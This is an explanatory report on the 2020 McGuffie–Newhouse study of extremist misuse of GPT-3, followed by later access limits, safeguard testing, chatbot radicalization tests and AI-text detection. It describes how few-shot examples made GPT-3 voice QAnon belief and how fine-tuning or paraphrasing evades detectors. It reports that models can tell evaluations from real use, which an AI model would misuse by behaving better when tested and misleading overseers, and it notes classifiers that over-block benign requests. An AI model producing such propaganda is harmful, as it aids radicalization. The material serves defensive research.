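# Kris McGuffie's recommendations for preventing extremist misuse of language models

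## What the 2020 study found and what it proposed

Kris McGuffie researches violent extremism and how to prevent it. In 2020 she was deputy director of the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. That September she and Alex Newhouse, the center's digital research lead, published *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They studied GPT-3, a text-generating system that OpenAI had opened to selected users three months earlier, to learn whether extremists could use such a system to write propaganda and win recruits. They concluded that extremists could, and that imitations of GPT-3 outside OpenAI's control posed the greater danger. They proposed considering five measures before those imitations arrived. The study does not separate their contributions, so this report credits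 the proposals to both.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue or answer text a person gives it, called the prompt. Researchers call the model's output synthetic text. CTEC had already worked on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, and the difference between the two models explains much of the alarm in the 2020 study.

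GPT-2 was an open-weight model, which meant anyone could download its parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), run it on their own machine and alter it. To make it produce propaganda, the CTEC team had to fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen texts until its output resembled them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), an OpenAI report by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, summarizes the exercise. Newhouse, McGuffie and CTEC's director, Jason Blazakis, assembled four sets of extremist material, one each for white supremacy, Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each set and checked the output for ideological consistency.

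For the white supremacist version, the researchers used the full manifestos of mass shooters and a modest rented computer, chosen to match what a group without state backing could afford. Training took 10 to 12 hours. The resulting model was convincing, but its output kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto whatever the prompt. Nobody could easily turn a white supremacist model into an Islamist one, so a propagandist who wanted a second ideology more or less had to start again.

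With GPT-3, the work shrank to writing a prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples of the wanted output, such as tweets, forum posts or emails, into the prompt, and the model continues in the same style with no further training. McGuffie and Newhouse put the gain in speed at "several magnitudes", which is loose but fair, since ten hours is 36,000 seconds and they report producing one of their extremist chatbots in "a few seconds". Neither figure includes the time it takes to find good examples. Abusers also needed less skill, because pasting in examples doesn't require the technical knowledge that fine-tuning does.

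One new obstacle to misuse was that OpenAI had not released GPT-3 for download. It sold access through an API, an interface that lets users send prompts to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can filter and monitor use or cut it off. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, the models were too large for most organizations to run, and the company could respond to misuse of a hosted service but not of a model that was open to all. It approved customers individually and reviewed each application before launch, asking, among other things, how open-ended the product was and who would use it. It also promised to end access for harmful uses, explicitly including radicalization.

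### How they tested it

CTEC got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's program for academic researchers. McGuffie and Newhouse took prompts from several kinds of extremist writing, including questions and answers, forum threads, short comments and manifestos. To avoid showing only the most striking results, they chose every printed sample from the first or second run of its prompt.

McGuffie and Alex Newhouse first asked GPT-3 plain questions, without examples, about the Wagner Group (a Russian mercenary force), QAnon (an American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal) and the Atomwaffen Division (a neo-Nazi group). It gave mostly neutral answers that they judged largely correct. They then repeated the QAnon questions after giving GPT-3 three sample answers in the voice of a believer. When first asked whether the anonymous figure behind QAnon was really a government insider, GPT-3 had answered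 that there was no evidence for it. With the three examples, it answered yes. It also kept up the believer's view on further questions that the examples did not cover. McGuffie and Newhouse considered this their central result because GPT-3 combined detailed knowledge of a subculture with a consistent slant on it, both of which an extremist would otherwise have to supply.

The forum tests used threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi site that ran from 2011 to 2017 and from which several violent groups emerged. When given part of a thread, GPT-3 continued it in several distinct voices. It also composed new threads whose opening posts were on subjects that fitted the site. After being shown two real antisemitic posts in Russian, it followed English instructions to write more in Russian. Its Russian was less grammatical than its English but still understandable. It also produced opening paragraphs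 for manifestos in different styles after being given the opening paragraph of one attacker's manifesto, a task that had required half a day of training when CTEC did it in 2019.

Why so much attention to forums, when manifestos are what make the news? The answer lies in how the authors understood radicalization, which they define as a process through which people become increasingly committed to violent extremism. Manifestos travel well and can inspire imitators, but recruitment mostly happens through social contact, or through what looks like social contact. From earlier research McGuffie and Newhouse drew four characteristics of content that helps the process along, and they designed prompts around them:

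- It builds a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow range of belief.
- It looks like real engagement in a large movement, even if the movement is small.
- It works under anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often and makes it harder to tell that a text is synthetic.
- It passes on knowledge and stories regularly and consistently enough to influence what people think, feel and do.

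A language model that can write a conversation in which six strangers agree with one another is more useful for radicalizing people than a manifesto. McGuffie and Alex Newhouse worried about a forum of mostly fake users, where a newcomer would find constant approval for extreme views and little dissent.

These findings rest on two specialists' reading of sample outputs. They published examples but gave no failure rate for the prompts and did not have outside readers compare synthetic posts with real ones. The prompts also came overwhelmingly from the far right, so the results support a claim about far-right text and only suggest one about other movements. The two specialists acknowledged that the underlying science was thin. Much of the research on online radicalization consisted of case studies, and it was still hard to say precisely how much the internet contributes to actual violence.

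### The fear of copycats

McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong, even though they had just used its service to write neo-Nazi forum threads. The most likely explanation is that the protection came mainly from restricting who could use the model and for what, and CTEC had permission to use it. Filters on the output were less advanced. VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*, published the same month, reported that OpenAI was still experimenting with them and hoped for one that could catch antisemitic content while allowing neutral discussion of Judaism.

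The authors feared what they called copycat models, meaning systems of similar ability to GPT-3 that others would build and run without its safeguards. In 2020 the threat was still some way off, because even hosting a model of that size took the resources of a large company. But once an unguarded model was available, its users would need neither those resources nor special knowledge, and the authors thought that "successful and efficient weaponization that requires little experimentation is likely". They expected extremists to generate text in bulk, alter it lightly and use automation to spread it through forums where readers would struggle to tell it from human writing.

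They considered that machine-written posts might fail to persuade extremists, who distrust almost everyone. Deepfakes had already made people warier of video, and awareness of synthetic text might likewise push readers toward sources they could verify. This did not reassure the authors much. Where conspiracy theories have persuaded people that the mainstream media lie, they saw "truth vacuums" that a constant supply of machine-written text could fill. They cited the historian Timothy Snyder, who argued that the Russian state broadcaster RT succeeded partly by conveying that all media lie and that only RT was honest enough to admit it. Snyder's example complicates some of their own proposals, because education about synthetic text helps if readers who learn to doubt then turn to better sources, and the audience he described did not.

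### The five measures

The proposals fill about half a page under the heading "Risk Mitigation". McGuffie and Newhouse begin by arguing that managing the technology requires partnerships between industry, government and civil society, because developers have clients to please, online platforms have to cope with text from models they did not build, and citizens and officials need to know how synthetic text reaches them. Most of the measures assign work to more than one of these sectors.

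| Measure | Who would act | Further proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong and consistent safeguards and restrictions on powerful language models | The models' creators and distributors | None |
| 2. Critical digital literacy, and awareness of synthetic text and automated posting, through media campaigns and other outreach | Government and civil society groups | Researchers and providers could contribute to and invest in educational programs for mass audiences |
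| 3. Detection models on online platforms, to reduce the spread of harmful synthetic content and expose it | Service providers and civil society | Researchers and providers of consumer-facing models could build simple detection and filtering tools into any publicly accessible system, ideally developing them alongside the models |
| 4. Norms in online communities that value identified and verified sources, especially on interactive platforms | Industry, government and civil society together | Coordination with mainstream social media platforms, so that users learn more about the risks of synthetic content |
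| 5. Advocacy for responsible and transparent use of the models, similar to that over facial recognition | No party named for the demand itself | AI research organizations and civil society groups could form formal partnerships and address the general public |

The first measure is the shortest, at one sentence, and the easiest for copycats to evade, because a developer who builds a model to avoid safeguards will not adopt any. The word "distributors" broadens it slightly to cover companies that host or pass on someone else's model. Otherwise, much of the work against copycats falls to people who deal with the text after it has been generated.

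The third measure takes two forms. A detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, can run on a social media platform regardless of where the text came from. A detector that comes bundled with a model depends on the developer's cooperation, as the safeguards do. The authors had no reason to think detection would be easy, because their own fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 had largely defeated an existing detector in 2019.

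McGuffie and Newhouse gave a lecture to students in early 2020, some months before the study came out, which The Middlebury Campus covered in *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020). McGuffie stressed the urgent need for policy in both the public and the private sector, and told the audience to vote, assemble and petition their governments, but she added, "Policy is important, but setting cultural and social norms is even more important." The joint study does not rank the two. Its fourth measure does propose a specific norm, that people in online communities should come to prefer sources whose identity someone has checked. This norm runs against the anonymity that the study lists among the characteristics of radicalizing content, and it would be a lot to ask of forums whose members come for the anonymity.

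McGuffie and Newhouse had already written about facial recognition, which the fifth measure uses as a comparison. Their 2019 opinion article in *The Hill* urged law enforcement to recognize the technology's pitfalls. The study does not specify which campaigns they had in mind or which tactics to copy. They wanted advocacy because they thought that, without a deliberate effort to reach ordinary people, discussion of AI safety and ethics could stay within "niche and elite communities". Newhouse repeated the appeal when the study came out, and Gizmodo Australia (2020) quoted his call for "strong advocacy for better norms, education, and policy" ahead of a coming wave of synthetic text. He and McGuffie also took their recommendations to the technology news site *The Register* that month, according to Phillips, who wrote CTEC's weekly news summary.

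### What the proposals leave open

The authors word their recommendations more firmly in some places than in others. In the executive summary, they urge governments, policymakers and the AI industry to begin investing "as soon as possible" in norms, public policy and education. Phillips (2020), announcing the study for CTEC, wrote that they "strongly recommended" this investment. The list of recommendations is milder. The authors introduce it as measures that "merit further consideration", and in the sub-proposals they describe what researchers and providers "could" do.

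The recommendations contain little that anyone could enforce. McGuffie and Newhouse set no threshold for a "powerful" model and no standard for a "strong" safeguard. They do not state how accurate a detector should be before a platform relies on it, what any of the measures would cost, who would pay, when the measures should be in place, or which should come first. Their summary gives public policy a prominent place, but they propose no legislation in the five measures, and the restrictions in the first are ones that companies impose on their own products. A developer with a one-page usage policy and a developer with a large enforcement team could both claim to have followed the advice. These omissions are forgivable in a short, early study of a model that few people had used, but they make the list more useful as a division of labor than as a plan.

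The other gap in the evidence, which McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledged, is that they tested what GPT-3 wrote but not how it affected people. They called for a survey of how believable and effective synthetic extremist content is on different kinds of platforms, and for a trial of wholly synthetic forum content with minimal human curation.

Other researchers soon studied whether such text was believable, and their results partly correct the 2020 study. CREST's *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, a guide from a British center for security research, credits McGuffie and Newhouse with a "much-needed first exploration" and describes a more systematic test. The researchers generated thousands of extremist texts with a fine-tuned model. Much of the output was obvious junk, and most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon of the group being imitated made small corrections.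 They concluded that nobody could yet mass-produce convincing extremist prose from an off-the-shelf model with one click, a more cautious judgment than the 2020 finding that short prompts yield compelling text "with very little experimentation". But when academics who had published on the language of the Islamic State read the better samples, unaware that some passages were synthetic, they attributed 87 percent of the fakes to the group, about the same share as for genuine passages. The journal version, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, likewise reports that the texts confused leading experts.

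Effectiveness has proved harder to measure than believability. Extremists have since begun using AI in earnest, but in *Global Extremism Papers* (2026), from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, the editors still complain that the threats are "asserted more often than they are measured".

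## Restricting access and building safeguards into models

McGuffie and Newhouse left the details of the safeguards to developers, who had to anticipate how extremists might use their models before anyone had measured the harm. In practice, developers decide who may use a model, test it before release, train it to refuse or redirect harmful requests, filter and monitor its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who abuse it.

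### Who gets to use the model

In 2020 OpenAI relied mainly on vetting GPT-3's customers and their products, while it worked on a filter that would label output as safe, sensitive or unsafe. Vetting lets a company turn down products so open-ended that users could generate anything with them, but it stops applicants with a bad purpose only if they are candid about it. It is also too slow for a company that wants millions of users, because a person has to read every application. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped its waiting list, and developers in the countries it served could sign up and start at once.

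The following June, OpenAI and two other companies that sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint principles for deploying them. They advised developers to publish rules of use and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, review of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. They also wanted developers to ban uses such as astroturfing, the faking of popular support, which is similar to the synthetic forum that McGuffie and Newhouse feared. The principles resemble the 2020 study's first measure but name specific tools, although they set no standard for how well any of the tools had to work.

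Developers still restrict access, but to guard against other dangers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those two fields can apply for Mythos. No one has to apply to get help writing a political post, so preventing extremist text now depends almost entirely on what the developer does after giving people access.

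### Testing before release

A company that opens its model to everyone needs to know beforehand how it will respond to malicious users. The company's usage policy lists the prohibited uses to test. OpenAI's policy bars using its models for terrorism and hate-based violence, and Anthropic's bars inciting or promoting violent extremism. Testers write prompts that break such rules and count how often the model responds harmlessly. They also send innocent prompts to measure how often it refuses when it shouldn't, and hold longer conversations because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several turns.

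Companies publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model handles prompts covered by the usage policy about as well as its predecessors did and raises concerns earlier in a conversation, for example by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Its summary has separate verdicts on chemical, biological and cyber risks but none on violent extremism.

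Of the risks covered in these summaries, influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, are the closest to extremist propaganda. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model handled influence operations in long conversations less well than Opus 5, though it improved on biological weapons. When Anthropic had models plan and run a simulated influence campaign, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was more capable than Opus 5. The model therefore has the skill, and its safety training and filters keep propagandists from using it.

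Pre-release tests have two weaknesses that better prompts won't fix. First, developers generally run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5. Second, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal workings could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This had so far changed the model's behavior only modestly, but the company thought the trend worth watching closely. If a model behaved better when tested, the figures in its system card would make it look better than it is.

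### Refusals, filters and closed accounts

In 2020, GPT-3 had almost no training in refusing requests, so three sample answers were enough to make it respond like a QAnon believer. Developers now train models to decline harmful requests or argue against them. This stops people who ask plainly, and probably most people who ask on impulse. It works poorly against someone who hides their purpose, because an extremist recruiter, a novelist and a content moderator can all have reason to request the same paragraph.

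Developers therefore have to balance the risk of refusing legitimate requests against the risk of helping with malicious ones. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks related to cyberattacks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5, by contrast, helped with harmless and ambiguous security work most often among the models Anthropic compared, but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic tested Opus without the additional protections it applies to the public product, so those results reflect the effect of training alone.

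Those additional protections include classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and replies and intervene when they detect a forbidden subject. They catch some of what training misses, but they also block some harmless requests. When Anthropic launched an earlier Fable model in June, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic accepted more of these errors than it wanted in the next version, writing in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". Such errors would do a different kind of harm when the subject is extremism, because the people blocked would include historians, journalists and members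 of the groups that extremists attack.

By November 2026 Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it could improve its "misuse classifiers", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei does not specify which misuse in that passage, but his examples earlier in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), are cyberattacks and biological weapons, the same fields that Fable's safeguards cover. The pause is very likely about those and not about propaganda. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that it is also separate from the six-week delay in training the company's next model. Efforts to prevent extremist misuse may still benefit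 if the company gets better at building classifiers in general.

Monitoring can detect patterns across an account's activity that a filter on single replies can't. One angry post about migrants is unremarkable, but four hundred variations on it from one account suggest a campaign, and the developer can then close the account. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company reports that it blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Closing an account interrupts a project and disrupts a heavy user more than a casual one. However, the user keeps any text already copied elsewhere and can try again under another name or go to another company.

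### Ten chatbots and 1,800 replies

In July 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group that studies extremism, published a test of how finished products handle a person with extremist views. A grant from the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the work. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined ten systems: six general-purpose chatbots from large developers, three companions marketed as friends or partners, and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a fringe social network that far-right extremists use.

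Two analysts held separate conversations with every system on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject they played a user in three phases, first curious and aggrieved, then already convinced, then wanting to act. The 180 conversations had ten prompts each and produced 1,800 replies. The first two prompts in each conversation were fixed. The analysts then followed a loose script and pressed harder when a system became more compliant, but they did not try to trick it into bypassing its safeguards. Both analysts scored each reply from 1, for no risk, to 5, for endorsing or assisting harm, and resolved most disagreements through discussion. A 4 meant that the system had clearly validated or reinforced a harmful belief, and replies that scored 4 or more counted as high-risk.

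| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama via Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
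| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya alone produced three quarters of the high-risk replies. It was most aggressive with users who were only curious. The analysts classed 97 percent of its replies to these users as active encouragement, and it often brought up conspiracy theories unprompted.

The nine mainstream systems gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. Companions gave 33 of these, a rate of about one in 16, compared with one in 51 for the general-purpose chatbots. The researchers may have caused some of that gap by configuring the companions as loyal, edgy, nonjudgmental friends, though people who use companions often want such a friend.

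Outright refusal was rare. Across all ten systems, the analysts recorded only 34 replies in which the chatbot declined to continue with the topic. Mainstream systems more often argued, rejecting the harmful claim or setting a boundary in about 55 percent of their replies, frequently at length and with suggestions for where to find help. In another fifth, they accepted the user's framing without challenge. Most of those replies were not high risk, but they offered the kind of steady approval that McGuffie and Newhouse expected a newcomer to find in a fake forum. Among the high-risk replies, the most common fault was endorsing a conspiracy theory, and direct incitement was less common.

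Average risk in the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected an extremist claim at first but adopted it by the end. Claude's score did not change. Part of the rise must reflect harder questions, because the analysts pushed on weak spots, though a real user looking for agreement would presumably push as well. The results by phase are more worrying. A reasonable safeguard would be strictest in the last phase, when users talked about acting on their beliefs. Replies in that phase had an average risk of 1.7, hardly different from the 1.8 for users who were merely curious, and accounted for 19 of the 54 high-risk replies.

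The study supports a firm conclusion about Arya but not about fringe chatbots in general, because it included only one. Comparisons among the mainstream systems are less reliable than the table suggests. Each system had 18 conversations, and replies within a conversation depend on one another, so the difference between two high-risk replies and five means little. The scores are analysts' judgments of text. Because the analysts were playing roles, the study could not measure whether such conversations change people's beliefs or behavior. The tested versions have also aged. Anthropic had already released Sonnet 5 as the upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 by the time the results appeared.

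### From the forum to the private conversation

McGuffie and Newhouse worried mainly about text that an extremist generates and posts for other people to read. Dukić and colleagues studied a person alone with a chatbot, which they regard as the more immediate danger. A chatbot offers that person unlimited attention and, if its developer has trained it to please, agreement with nobody else present to object. It can't supply the crowd of apparent believers that made synthetic forums frightening in 2020, but it can do harm without an extremist setting it up.

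Dukić and colleagues cite the man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had a long attachment to a Replika companion, which he came to believe was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot affirmed him as his plan developed, though it did not explicitly advocate terrorism. A propaganda filter would have found little in any single reply.

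Developers can monitor conversations with a hosted chatbot more easily than synthetic posts on forums. Once someone copies a post into a forum, the developer can no longer track it, and platforms have to detect it. A chatbot conversation takes place entirely on the developer's computers, so the company can follow its direction, with some loss of privacy for the user. To use this advantage, the company has to judge whole conversations instead of single replies, so Dukić and colleagues call for safety tests that run over many turns. Banning a troubled user may protect the company but send the user to a worse chatbot. Besides refusing requests and closing accounts, Dukić and colleagues want companies to refer users to help before any threat is imminent and to have clear procedures for reporting the most serious cases.

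They go further and suggest that chatbots might help with prevention. In their tests, Claude recognized where a conversation was heading and encouraged the user to talk to trusted people. They say any such use should require independent evaluation and the involvement of human specialists. These conditions seem the minimum, since the evidence is a good score from researchers who were only pretending to be radicalized.

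### Copycats and open models

Arya is close to what McGuffie and Newhouse meant by a copycat. Changes that OpenAI or Anthropic make to their own models don't affect Arya's replies. Amodei argues that good practice still spreads between companies through a "Race to the Top". He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to a rival, customers can do the same, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This may well work among firms that compete for the same engineers and customers. There is no obvious reason it would influence a company whose product appeals to users because it reflects their ideology.

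The 2020 study addressed its first measure to distributors as well as creators, and app stores are distributors. Apple and Google had banned Gab's social media app from their stores in 2017, yet Dukić and colleagues note that Gab's AI app appeared in both in February 2026. Stores can refuse a product whose developer won't restrain it. People could still reach it through a browser, but they wouldn't find it by searching the store on their phones.

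Arya's rate of high-risk replies was 27 times the mainstream rate, but mainstream chatbots probably give more high-risk replies in total, because their hundreds of millions of users are likely to hold more than 27 times as many conversations of this kind. The UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation took a similar view in a 2023 report cited by Dukić and colleagues, saying that mainstream models may pose a greater risk than chatbots built by terrorists. Safeguards that bind only the large developers therefore still cover much of the danger in private conversation, but much less of the danger from propaganda, because a propagandist needs only one compliant model and will look for it.

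Open-weight models make that search easier. By the summer of 2022, the international research collaboration BigScience had released BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. An open-weight model can come with decent safeguards. DeepSeek-R1, which Dukić and colleagues list as open-weight, scored level with ChatGPT. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the score applies only to the version the analysts tested.

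Supporters of open release answer that secrecy also does harm. Outsiders can examine an open model without asking its maker's permission, as CTEC did when it fine-tuned GPT-2. Small firms, universities and poorer countries can build on it, and a few companies can't decide what everyone else may ask. Supporters also say that risk should be measured by what a new model adds to what extremists can already do. Extremists have always written their own propaganda, and in the British tests that CREST described, most synthetic extremist text still needed corrections from someone who knew the movement.

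The counterargument is that a company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its own machines. Researchers can also examine a closed model with the developer's permission, as CTEC did with GPT-3, though the developer can withdraw access from critics. The CREST tests used an older model, so they give little indication of how much correction the output of newer ones needs.

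Where propaganda is concerned, the case for releasing models openly is stronger now than it was in 2020. No one outside OpenAI could download a model like GPT-3 then, so withholding it delayed extremists' access. Now that capable open models are available, withholding another that writes equally well barely hinders extremists. The case for withholding a model is still strong if it can do something that earlier open models can't, such as run a convincing influence campaign with little human help.

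## Detecting machine-written propaganda

Once extremists can download a capable model, the next chance to stop its output is when they post it. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended that online platforms and civil society groups use detection models to "shine a spotlight on nefarious synthetic content". But software that recognizes synthetic content may be useless for recognizing nefarious content, and vice versa.

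### Three tasks for a moderator

A platform that wants to remove terrorist propaganda has to recognize it whether a person or a language model wrote it. Platforms block known propaganda by hash-matching. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of a file that reviewers have identified as propaganda, then blocks uploads with matching hashes. To detect new propaganda, platforms need classifiers trained on earlier examples or people to read it.

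Generative AI makes propaganda harder to detect even when it doesn't matter whether a machine made it. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, an explainer from an organization that works to disrupt terrorists online, describes an analysis of 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. A propagandist could turn one image into thousands of variants with different fingerprints, or alter old propaganda until its hash no longer matches the original's. The analysts judged that extremists were mainly using AI to speed up work that people still directed. The collection shows that extremists had adopted the tools, but not what share of their propaganda was AI-generated, because it includes no human-made items for comparison. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, which draws on 307 items posted between January 2025 and February 2026, has the same limitation.

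Detecting machine-written text is a separate task from detecting propaganda. A detector that does the first well will flag a harmless machine-written recipe and pass a manifesto that a terrorist wrote. Sometimes a platform also needs to prove which model wrote a text, for example to ask the developer to close an account. A detector's score is too weak to prove this. Proof usually depends on a watermark that the developer put in the text or a copy of the text that it kept.

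### How detectors, watermarks and provenance records work

A detector works from the text alone. Many are classifiers, whose makers collect texts by people and by models and train a program to tell them apart. Others run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it. In the simplest version, the score of a text of n words is its average log-probability:

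score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word n | all earlier words)]

Models favor probable words, so a high score suggests that a model wrote the text. With either kind of detector, the operator chooses a threshold and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more synthetic text but produces more false positives (human texts labeled as synthetic).

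Watermarking requires the developer's cooperation because the watermark is added as the model writes. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into two halves, green and red, and makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green words. About half the words in human text should be green. If the watermark raises that share to 70 percent, a 200-word text would contain about 140 green words, and the odds of getting at least that many by chance are less than one in a million. A 20-word post with the same share would contain 14 green words, and chance would produce at least that many about one time in 17.

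A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from. The developer's software computes a hash of the finished content, adds facts such as the date and the model's name, and signs the package with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the developer signed it and that nobody has changed the content since. Provenance records suit photographs better than forum posts, because the record is attached to the file and is lost when a user copies a paragraph into a text box. Alternatively, a developer can log everything its model writes and search the log for close matches to a suspect text. This method still works after the text is copied, but it reduces users' privacy somewhat.

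### The Grover test

McGuffie and Newhouse had already seen a detector perform poorly. In 2019 CTEC tested Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, on text from the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Grover's developers had argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that it was a strong detector because it was a strong generator. According to OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, Grover missed most of the synthetic text but correctly labeled almost all of the human text.

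The researchers saw some use in this lopsided result. They argued that if a detector almost never flags human writing, then flags on even one or two percent of the posts across a network would justify suspicion.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, 1 percent of them synthetic, and a detector that catches 2 percent of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human ones. It will flag 200 of the 10,000 synthetic posts and 990 of the 990,000 human posts. Only about 17 percent of the flags are right, so a moderator who deleted every flagged post would mostly delete posts written by people. The low catch rate contributes to this as much as the rarity of synthetic posts does. If the detector caught 90 percent of synthetic posts, about 90 percent of its flags would be right.

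If the moderator examines one network of 1,000 posts and finds 20 flags, the false-positive rate determines how suspicious that is. At 0.1 percent, human authors would produce about one flag, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At 1 percent, they would produce ten on average, and about 0.3 percent of such networks would have 20 or more. Finding 20 is still suspicious if the moderator already had a reason to look, but a platform that screened 10,000 innocent networks would find about 30 with that many flags. At 2 percent, human authors would produce 20 flags on average.

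CTEC's argument therefore works for networks but not for single posts, and only if the detector's false-positive rate is low and known and its errors are independent from one post to the next. The errors are not independent if, for example, the members of a forum all paste the same slogan. A detector that wrongly flags the slogan once will flag every copy, so 20 flags may come from a single mistake.

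### How well detectors perform now

The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary human prose. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false-positive rates. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted essays labeled "mixed" as AI. Rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, since each applicant submitted several essays and one wrong flag was enough, and the same risk is greater for an account with 500 posts.

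Small tests can't show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for CTEC's argument. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran the same two detectors on 200 human texts and found no false positives, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts would get that result about one time in seven. A platform would need to test roughly 3,000 human texts without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, and those texts would have to resemble the posts on its site.

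Small changes to a text can make a detector flag far more human writing than it was set to flag. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set nine detectors to flag 1 percent of clean human text, then altered the human texts, for instance by adding invisible characters. The worst affected detectors flagged nearly all the altered texts. Cleaning up the characters and spacing before running the detectors largely prevented these errors. One detector also flagged 61 percent of human texts cut to 50 words, and many forum posts are shorter than that. If a website added the same hidden characters to every post, the errors would also be strongly correlated across posts.

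Even a correct flag can mislead, because detectors also flag human writing that an AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts edited in this way. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent, depending on the period the abstracts came from. On a forum, such a flag might mean only that someone writing in a second language had asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two products gave different labels to 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram labeled 108 of those as AI and GPTZero labeled them as human.

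All of this concerns false alarms. Catching text that someone has designed to blend in is harder still. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, took the position of a moderately skilled propagandist and generated 505,159 posts on 11 divisive topics, including migration and abortion. They used GPT and Llama models, both as supplied and after fine-tuning on up to 2,000 real tweets, which cost at most $26 per model. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning had a drastic effect on accuracy (guessing scores about 50 percent):

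| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| A detector trained on output from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

A moderator could rarely build the detector in the middle row, because extremists will not hand over their model for training. Training on a closely related model instead worked poorly. Even without fine-tuning, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 62 percent when the researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o a real tweet to imitate, much as CTEC had given GPT-3 examples.

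These posts were short, in English and in the style of X, and Dawkins and colleagues think detectors may do better on sites with longer posts. Detectors and models have both changed since then. Still, fine-tuning is the obvious way for a propagandist to reproduce a movement's jargon, and it tends to make extremist text harder to detect as well as more credible.

Rewriting AI text, which McGuffie and Newhouse expected extremists to do, has mixed effects on detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one detector caught 99.5 percent of AI text, but only 67.5 percent after another model had rewritten it. Yet light rewriting generally made AI text easier to distinguish from human text, because the second model added its own patterns. *ARB* (2026) cites a clearer result, in which translating, summarizing or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered trained detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

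### Can experts do better?

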